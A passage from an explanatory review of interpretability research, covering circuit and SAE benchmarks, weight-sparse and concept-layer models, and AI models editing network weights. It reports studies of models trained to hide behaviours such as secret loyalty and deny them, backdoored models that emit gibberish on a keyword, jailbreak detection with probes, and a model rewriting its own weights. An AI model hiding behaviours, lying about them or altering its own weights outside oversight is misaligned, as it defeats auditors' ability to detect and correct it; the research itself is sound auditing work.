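Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the data. It got some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than plain EAP with Llama on multiple-choice questions (0.45 compared with 0.09). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the metric. They did not compare how much compute the methods used, and the teams reported no results for many combinations of model and task.

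In the track for variables, adding nonlinear steps raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. The score alone would not show which of these had happened.

### Do the methods help with anything?

Testing a method on a practical task avoids having to decide which circuit is the true one. If the method reveals something real about a model, it should let people do something they couldn't do as well before.

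*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs, most of them trained on Gemma 2 2B or a model with 160 million parameters, on eight measures. These include how well single features match known concepts, and whether ablating some features can remove one kind of knowledge without damaging others. SAEs with a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, the usual test, did not reliably score better on these measures.

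SAEBench soon became the usual test for SAEs. Chanin (2026), who helped build it, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found two unsound. The first checks whether ablating features for a concept such as gender stops a classifier from using that concept to guess someone's profession. The second checks whether ablating the features for one concept leaves classifiers for related concepts intact. When Chanin ablated 500 features at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so training appeared to make the SAEs worse.

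Some scores were also very noisy. With 50 features, the second measure averaged 0.094 for one SAE, but the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 to show a reliable difference. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance variation, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

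Steering, which means changing what a model writes by altering its activations, has its own benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), on which even simple baselines did better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen partly dispute this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The way features were chosen may therefore partly explain the earlier result. But the simpler methods also rely on labelled examples, and an SAE's main attraction is that it can find concepts without them.

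### Google DeepMind's negative result

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 on whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, and it takes very little compute to train.

The team trained probes on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. They also held out 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They expected SAEs to do well on these held-out prompts, since a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

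The linear probe did better instead, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Around 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

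The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because they had helped the team notice that only the harmless training prompts included questions, and the team removed such clues before training either kind of probe. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines could also reveal accidental patterns like this.

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had similar results. The decision seems reasonable for a team that wants to monitor models, but their result doesn't show that circuits made of features are wrong. A linear probe can detect a harmful request without showing how the model recognises it. The team also accepts that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept inside the model.

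*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well tools help to find hidden behaviours, which is closer to what an auditor would want. The team trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. They then gave an AI agent various tools for investigating these models. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide range of prompts for the model under investigation, which requires no knowledge of circuits. The training method also greatly affected how easy the models were to audit. A score on such a test therefore partly depends on that method, and real hidden behaviours may arise differently.

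### Shared tools

Researchers also standardise their work by using the same software. SAEBench's results are on Neuronpedia, where anyone can compare SAEs across measures. Anthropic's open-source library for attribution graphs lets different groups build and prune their graphs in the same way. But the library needs a trained transcoder for each model, and when it launched in 2025 it covered only models of one or two billion parameters.

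Before *CircuitKIT* (2026), researchers had to join several programs by hand to find a circuit, score it and use it to change a model. *CircuitKIT* does all three on models with several billion parameters. It also turns ordinary datasets into pairs of normal and contrasting prompts, which should make it easier to study tasks beyond the few in common use.

Few groups can load larger models, so most need remote access to study them. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's activations, and NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) is a service that runs NNsight code on its own hardware. In 2024, NDIF began to offer access to Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 40% as many parameters as Kimi K2. If a service like this hosted K2, outsiders could check a circuit in it without owning the hardware.

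### Has anyone made circuit evidence compulsory?

No standards body, regulator or auditor appears to require developers to provide circuit evidence, and such a rule would be hard to write at present. If a regulator asked for a circuit with 85% faithfulness, a developer could try several kinds of ablation and report the one that passed. The regulator could specify the ablation, but researchers still disagree about which kind to use.

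There is still a good case for a single standard. Without one, researchers who propose a method also choose how to test it, and readers can't easily tell whether a gain comes from the method or the test. A common test can also settle comparisons that separate tests leave open. Earlier work had found little difference between ACDC and a rival method that learns which nodes to keep, but ACDC did clearly better on InterpBench.

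The main argument against adopting a standard test early is that existing tests keep turning out to be flawed. Chanin's audit came 14 months after SAEBench. If a regulator had adopted the two failed measures in the meantime, developers would have had a reason to prefer worse SAEs. Mueller and colleagues also warn that researchers who keep studying the same tasks may get better only at those tasks, and they intend MIB to change as the field does. The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters and no experts, so the benchmark gives no guidance on how to treat a router.

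A standard for what researchers report would avoid most of these problems. Researchers wouldn't have to agree on which score is right, and others could recalculate the results when someone developed a better one.

### What a report on a trillion-parameter model would need

For others to check a circuit in a model like K2, its discoverers would have to state at least the following:

- What they put in place of each ablated activation, and at which tokens. For averages, they would need to say which prompts the average covers, and whether an expert's average includes tokens on which it didn't run. They would also need to say whether they let the router change its choices after an ablation.
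- Every normal and contrasting prompt, including any they dropped because the model got them wrong, and which prompts they kept back for testing. *Certified Circuits* (2026) is an attempt to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data. Without such a guarantee, the authors should at least rerun the search on resampled and reworded prompts.
- Whether the units are heads, experts, neurons or features, and how they counted the circuit's size. A circuit of ten experts contains about 20,000 neurons in K2, so "ten nodes" could mean very different things. If they used features, others would need the trained dictionary and its reconstruction error.
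- The scores of the full model, the empty circuit and random circuits of the same size, as well as the circuit from a cheap method such as EAP. If they claim that the circuit is useful for detecting something, they should also train a linear probe on the same examples.
- How many forward and backward passes the search took, on what hardware, and how many settings they tried before choosing one.
- The exact version of the weights and the precision at which they ran the model. Rounding weights to four bits can change activations slightly, and a slight change may be enough to send a token to a different expert.

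Checking a circuit would take far less compute than searching for one. At the speed assumed earlier, testing ten circuit sizes in K2 on 1,000 short prompts would take just over a minute, although software for ablating edges would be slower. Loading the model is harder, because Kimi K3's weights alone would need at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB each.

Outsiders could run the check on a closed model only if the developer let them. The developer could run their ablations on its own servers and return the results, much as NDIF does for open models, without sharing the weights. But outsiders would then have to trust that the developer had run the right model and made the changes they asked for.

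## Does a model have to give up capability to be easier to read?

All the methods described so far start with a model trained only to predict text. A developer could instead train a model to be easier to read from the start, but this may reduce its performance or require more compute. Published estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute, largely because researchers mean different things by "easier to read".

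### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which each neuron reads from and writes to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell steadily over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Kimi K2 is sparse in a different way, because it skips whole experts but has hardly any zero weights in the experts it runs.

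The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. Their circuits are made of very small units. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads or writes a single number in the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. To find a circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch, froze the switched-off nodes at their average activation, and trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while still reaching a loss of 0.15 on the task. That loss corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

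The measure of legibility was the average number of edges in a circuit across the tasks. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

### A circuit with nine weights

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, as long as both ends match. One of the sparse models picks the right closing mark with a circuit of 12 nodes and nine edges:

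- Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either type of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the other neuron's as its value. Its query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
- The copied value is positive or negative, and this decides which closing mark the model predicts.

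Unlike the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, this description goes down to individual weights. The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might have been able to find the circuit without choosing a task first.

Other circuits were less tidy. The one that decides whether to close a nested list has six main channels with 283 connections, and the team left out other parts with 1,217 more connections. The team chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

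The list circuit did lead to a good test, however. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues checked this on the full model, and it did close long nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

These tasks are still very easy. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

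### What the small circuits cost

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's loss on ordinary code against the average size of its circuits. When they kept the total number of parameters fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. Making the model wider improved this tradeoff along the whole curve. When the number of nonzero weights stayed fixed, wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits. Doubling the width under that constraint gives twice as many neurons with half as many connections each.

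That curve doesn't account for compute. The team estimates that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one. If that ratio held for Kimi K2, a server that now processes 14,000 tokens a second would process between 14 and 140.

Hardware accounts for much of this. GPUs are fast mainly because they have special units for multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on these units and about 60 trillion, a sixteenth as many, on its more flexible units. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a program can use the fast units, which then mostly multiply by zero, or the slower flexible ones. During training, it must also calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep.

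Better software would help, but OpenAI's team thinks sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency, even on specialised chips, because scattered connections take up more space. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes both the compute and scaling problems as unsolved. The team therefore doesn't propose to train frontier models this way. It suggests, among other things, building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones.

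### Are the small circuits real?

The reliability of the 16-fold figure depends on the method used to find the circuits. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was weaker.

Drori then tried a nonsense task: outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

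Another task used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names had different genders in every prompt used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model must have been matching the first name, because it was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those prompts, so the search had found a rule that the model wasn't using.

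Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He also replaced switched-off nodes with zeros, which made the circuits smaller, and suspects that replacing them with their averages might have given more faithful circuits of around 100 nodes. OpenAI's team used averages, so their circuits could still be right. Even so, his results show that a small circuit is weak evidence of a readable model, because the search can build one that the model doesn't use.

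In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to flag the tokens where the weight should matter. If the program is right, restoring the weight only at the flagged tokens should repair most of the damage, and restoring it only at the other tokens should repair little. The program had to meet both conditions on new text and flag no more than half of all tokens.

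| Model | Training text | Weights at zero | Explained on the original text | Reliably explained on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | simple stories | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | simple stories | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | general text | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

*Percentages in the last two columns are of nonzero weights in the MLPs.*

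The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. But the dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so it has roughly eight times as many explainable ones, though they are much harder to find. At least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still have no reliable explanation.

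### Can a sparse model explain a dense one?

If readable models are too inefficient to use, they might still help researchers understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. They penalised translation errors, and they penalised the sparse model when switching between the two models partway through a forward pass made predictions worse.

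They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. So the two models share at least some representations. But the experiments covered only two tasks in a four-layer dense model, and the team chose the nodes by hand. The experiments also didn't show that the dense model computes those signals the way the sparse one does.

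A bridged partner for a model like K2 would be enormously expensive if it covered everything K2 can do. The team suggests training one only on a narrow, important area, such as deception or refusal.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead further trains an existing model to make its attention sparser, while aiming to keep its performance. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones more than chance would predict, but the overlap was limited. The extra training had reorganised the computation. This is fine if the developer releases the sparser model, but a circuit in that model may be a poor guide to the original.

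### Readable neurons at no apparent cost

An earlier experiment seemed to make models more readable almost for free. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. For a vector $x$ of inputs to an MLP's neurons, they used

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where the softmax gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, with much larger shares for larger inputs. Neurons therefore compete. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter in each place. This penalises a network that spreads one concept over many neurons.

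On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step (LayerNorm) after it removed this loss in performance. Models of up to about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To measure legibility, team members looked at the passages that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that covered 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons for which they found such a rule rose between versions from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

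The normalisation step probably explains why performance recovered. It rescales the whole vector, so a concept spread thinly over many neurons shrinks at first and then returns to full size. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations would never see it. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility, and later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, especially for designs that push the strongest activations towards a single meaning. Some of the apparent gain in legibility may therefore have come from hiding the confusing parts.

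### Building concepts into the model

Outside research on language models, some people doubt that a model has to give up capability to be easier to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that trying to explain opaque models can perpetuate bad practice, and that people should use interpretable models in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box and says that most people never try to build an alternative.

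If that is right, models for such decisions can often be made legible without losing any capability, and few people have checked. The argument is most convincing for structured data, such as a table with columns for age and previous convictions, because each column already means something to a person. A language model receives tokens and has to form its own concepts, so we can infer little about the loss of capability on text from a small loss on tables.

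The company Guide Labs claims a low cost for text as well. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Between the transformer and its output, they inserted a layer that represents more than 33,000 named concepts. The logit for an output token $y$ is then exactly

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

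where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't cover. The model had to learn these concepts, so the company built a system to label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

The design also helps with one of the problems of ablation. Steerling is a diffusion model, trained to fill in hidden words. Hiding a word later to test whether it mattered therefore gives the model the same type of input as in training. Ablating heads or neurons inside the model doesn't have this advantage.

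Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute and report a small loss of capability that doesn't grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up under 1% of a frontier model's. They also report that Steerling scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models on average across benchmarks, though those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

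The benchmark result shows that the model is reasonably good, but it doesn't measure how much capability was given up for legibility, because those other models also differ in their data and architecture. The runs with and without the layer are better evidence. The company describes the penalty in those runs as a fixed offset in "scaling exponents", but the penalty itself may not be fixed. Such exponents often describe only the best balance between model size and data. If the offset were in the exponent that links loss to compute, the penalty would slowly grow. Suppose the reducible part of the loss fell as $C^{-0.050}$ for an ordinary model and $C^{-0.049}$ for the interpretable one, where $C$ is compute and the two start out equal. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the interpretable model would need 15% more compute to match the ordinary model's loss, and after a millionfold increase,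 33% more.

The more important limitation is that Steerling's explanation of an answer can list the concepts that contributed to it, but not how the underlying transformer computed which concepts applied. Someone looking for a circuit in Steerling would still have to analyze an ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head. A concept's label can also be incomplete, for example if the direction for "sports" also carries information about gender.

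### Do models get easier to read as they grow?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested whether ordinary scaling makes models easier to interpret, which would let developers gain some interpretability without giving up capability. In tests with human participants and nine image models, neither larger models nor larger datasets helped, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than some older ones.

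This appears to contradict Cammarata's finding that larger image models have narrower neurons. But he changed the size of essentially one architecture, whereas the nine models also differed in design, which could hide an effect of size. Narrower neurons may also be no easier to recognise. Elhage and colleagues found that a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small language model seemed to split into neurons for particular characters in a larger one, yet about a third of the neurons in their ordinary models passed the quick test at every size. If a third of the 47 million neurons in K2, a trillion-parameter model, were readable at a glance, more than 30 million would not be.

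"Scale" also covers several changes that may have opposite effects. In OpenAI's sparse models, extra width made circuits smaller, but training on more text generally made them larger, even though it improved the loss. In the Guide Labs experiments, all the interpretability measures improved with compute, but they include how accurately the model identifies the concepts it was taught. A more capable model would probably do that better whether or not it was easier to understand.

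### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Comparing a readable model with an ordinary one can mislead, whether the two are matched on compute or on loss. If they use the same compute, the readable model may have smaller circuits just because it has learned less. A comparison at equal loss, such as OpenAI's curve, doesn't show how much extra compute the readable model needs to reach that loss. A study should therefore report this extra compute, along with how legible both models are at the same loss. For Steerling, the total should include the compute used to label a trillion tokens.

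Equal loss seems to be a reasonable stand-in for equal ability. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starts. But more training text lowered the loss and enlarged the circuits, so two models with the same loss can differ in legibility because one was trained on more text. Comparisons should also match the amount of training data, or at least report it.

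A comparison between models with the same backbone can still be unfair if their parameter counts differ. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), several small language models share a four-layer design and training schedule, but the ordinary one has 4.2 million parameters and the largest interpretable one has 9.8 million. The concept parts of the paper's Steerling-style model make up about 31% of its parameters, compared with 4% in the 8-billion-parameter original. In a test on tiny models, the extra parameters could therefore hide a loss of performance, or make the overhead at full size seem much larger than it is.

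The level of sparsity matters as well. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) covers five levels with three random starts each, but its main comparison uses 75% zeros, partly to keep the graphs readable. That is far below the 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models.

Legibility is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because designers tend to measure what their design improves. Softmax linear units favour strong activations with one meaning, and the test covered only strong activations. OpenAI's search rewards small circuits, and its measure of legibility is circuit size. A better test would be to have people or AI agents use explanations of each model to predict its mistakes on new inputs, with equal time for each model. OpenAI made a prediction of this kind about long lists, but only for one circuit.

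The models in the comparison also need to be large. The experiment with softmax linear units used the largest model of any described here, at about 50 billion parameters, and most of the gain in readable neurons disappeared at that size.

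## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

Although a model built to be readable may be less capable, studying how an ordinary model works may show researchers how to repair it or design a better one. It is hard to show that this has happened, because researchers who cite an interpretability paper might have arrived at their successful design without it. For each case below, it helps to ask what the researchers understood, what improved, and whether the improvement depended on that understanding.

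### Induction heads and the search for a cheaper attention

The best-known case begins with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it the first time. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that these heads might explain most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

Around the same time, other researchers were trying to replace attention, because its compute grows with the square of the text's length. Some worked on state space models (SSMs), which read the text once and carry forward a fixed-size summary. These models were faster on long texts but worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used small artificial tasks to find out why. In one task, named after induction heads, a special token appears once among random ones. When it appears again at the end, the model has to output whatever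 followed it the first time. A small attention model scored 100%, while an earlier kind of SSM scored about 36%.

The team then designed a layer, H3, that could do the task:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are computed from each token, much as in attention, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The inner SSM stores recent tokens, so multiplying its output by $V$ can link a token to the one before it. The outer SSM stores these links, and multiplying by $Q$ retrieves the relevant one when the earlier token of the pair appears again. Previous token heads and induction heads split the task in a similar way.

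H3 came close to a transformer on web text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea further and also used recall tasks, some from interpretability research, to choose between designs. In models of a few hundred million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training compute.

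Interpretability research informed both designs, as both papers acknowledge, mainly by providing a good test. Writing that test takes only a one-sentence description of what induction heads do, without knowing which heads are involved or how they are wired. H3's other main task, associative recall, goes back at least to *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), years before anyone described an induction head. The older task might have led to the same design, but it was a less sensitive test, since the earlier SSM scored 86% on it.

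Neither H3 nor Hyena appears to have become the core of a leading language model, although developers of closed models disclose too little for anyone to be sure. Mamba, a better-known SSM from 2023, did adapt part of H3's design and also used an induction task as a test. Models that combine attention with layers that need less compute are now common, but many of those layers come from separate work on linear attention. The models most clearly based on Hyena are models of DNA.

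### Repairing a language model by editing its weights

A more direct case is *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which appeared on 2 November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of much smaller networks and asked it to read, repair or write them without any training. The result that drew the most attention was a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 0.8 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers.

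Qwen often repeated the same reasoning until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, 93% of its answers hit that limit. Astra could read and change Qwen's weights in Python and run up to 50 batches of practice problems, but it couldn't use gradients. The fault was easy to notice because 85 of the first 96 answers hit the limit, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

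Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream, which the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 were writing. Astra subtracted this direction from the output vectors of 64 neurons in each layer. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.016% of the model. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

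Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. Most of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* and found that every MATH-500 answer the unedited model finished was correct. The unedited model could already solve many of the problems but almost never finished an answer.

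Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. It scored 6.8% before editing and between 7.0% and 7.7% afterwards, regardless of how many practice runs were allowed. The news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause to remove. Astra had therefore removed an obstacle from Qwen without adding mathematical ability. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma has only a third as many parameters as Qwen and may have had little hidden ability to release. A larger model that doesn't loop would have been a better control.

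### Did the repair require understanding?

Kundu gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same task and budgets, with the grading rules fixed in advance. Claude's edit worked at least as well, but Claude did not try to remove the looping direction that Astra had found.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Instruction following (IFEval) | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
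| Original, tested by Takehi and colleagues | none | 7.9% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Astra's edit | 131,072 | 48.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |
| Original, tested by Kundu | none | 6.7% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude's edit | 6,144 | 58.1% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
| Temperature part of Claude's edit | 1,024 | 20.9% | 52.2% | 79.0% |

*Both edits are from the runs with a budget of 50 batches.*

Claude changed only the last step, where the model turns its final vector into logits. It made "Wait", the word that began most of the repeated passages, less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. It also multiplied all the logits by 0.68. Text-generation software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature before it picks a word, so this was the same as raising the temperature from 0.6 to about 0.88. If "Wait" leads the next-best word by 3 logits, it is $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely as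 that word at a temperature of 0.6 but only about 30 times as likely at 0.88, so loops break more easily.

The temperature part alone accounted for 28% of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. Anyone can change the temperature without editing the weights, and when Kundu ran the unedited model at a temperature of 1.0, it scored 19.6% in a single test. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, which is the default, none of its 256 answers to four easy problems reached the limit. The headline gain is therefore relative to the model's performance under one particular group of settings, though a common one for tests of reasoning.

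Claude had to find out what was wrong with the model, but reading practice answers was enough for that. It considered removing an internal direction but decided against it, because the difference between looping and finished answers also reflected ordinary reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. Each budget had only one run, so the ten-point lead over Astra's edit may not mean much, but the internal analysis wasn't necessary for a gain of this size.

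*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Salloum and Ali built an optimiser that contained no language model and improved on Astra's repair with fewer forward passes. However, they based it on Astra's published logs, so it may have benefited from what Astra had already worked out. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns more generally that an edit that raises a benchmark score may have come from search rather than understanding.

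Interpretability findings also informed the design of one method. Earlier work had found that examples in a prompt act largely through one direction in the residual stream, which stays nearly the same whatever the question. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI editors wrote the effect of sixteen examples into a model's weights. The result was about as good as fine-tuning, so a developer who can already fine-tune the model gains little from it.

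### What the replications and the critics found

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on small networks, but not the Qwen edit, over three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra again wrote networks that played the video game Breakout well. They scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original study. Astra wrote them in one reply, without running any code.

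These networks were ordinary programs written as weights. Two AI models independently translated one of them into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. When Astra had to write a network to recognise handwritten digits, a task no simple program can do, accuracy averaged 50%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%. Astra's networks also played worse than the Python programs it wrote for the same games, so writing weights by hand gave no advantage even where it worked.

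Kundu found something similar when Claude repaired two failing game controllers. One went from never succeeding to always succeeding, and the other to succeeding 85.6% of the time. But nine of the ten edits switched off the trained network and ran a textbook controller in its place, which is a useful repair but requires no understanding of the network.

Reactions to the MIT study ranged from alarm to irritation. Some observers speculated that a future AI could edit its own weights and set off runaway self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Goworek and colleagues collect several objections. Matthew Honnibal complained that the study's claim of reading weights "natively" covers very different set-ups, many of which used Python or ran the network. Curtis Pyke pointed out that the gain in mathematics shrinks sharply with other sampling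 settings. Neel Nanda thought the paper was cool but that it showed nothing spookier than a model that is surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research.

If Nanda is right, AI systems may become more capable by training on published interpretability research. Astra multiplied weight matrices together to find the heads that copy earlier text in small language models. Elhage and colleagues had published this method, but nobody had mentioned it to Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably has these abilities only because it was trained on earlier experiments by people. Goworek and colleagues also mention this possibility, but they suspect that training on long coding tasks contributed too, because models could write a good game-playing program about a generation before they could write the same strategy as weights. Nobody outside OpenAI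 can check how much each kind of training mattered.

The same skills have so far been less useful for safety. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one of which would write gibberish whenever its input contained a secret keyword, and asked Astra to identify the tampered model from the weights alone. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts when the tampering ran throughout training, but in only seven of ten when it came at the end. Someone guessing would do that well about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described the hidden behaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour lacks two advantages present in Qwen's case, where the fault appeared on almost every practice problem and a score showed whether each edit had helped.

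A model can also edit its own weights, though the gains so far are small. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the outlet's automated newsroom, describes work by Fan and colleagues with a 27-billion-parameter model. In eight sessions with one version of the set-up, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another added four points, and the third made no reliable difference. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on each other. Smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

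### Using a model's features to train it

Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training to see what a model is learning and steer it towards what the developer wants. It calls this programme "intentional design". Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they make models better.

In the programme's clearest published result, *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire trained probes that read the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B and flag claims the model has probably invented. They then trained the model to correct its own answers, using other readings of its activations as the reward. After the whole process, the model was 58% less likely to make up facts than the original, and it scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

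If the original model invented 20 of every 100 claims, a 58% reduction would bring that down to about eight. That makes the model safer to rely on and more useful, and a developer would count it as a gain in capability even if its benchmark scores stayed the same.

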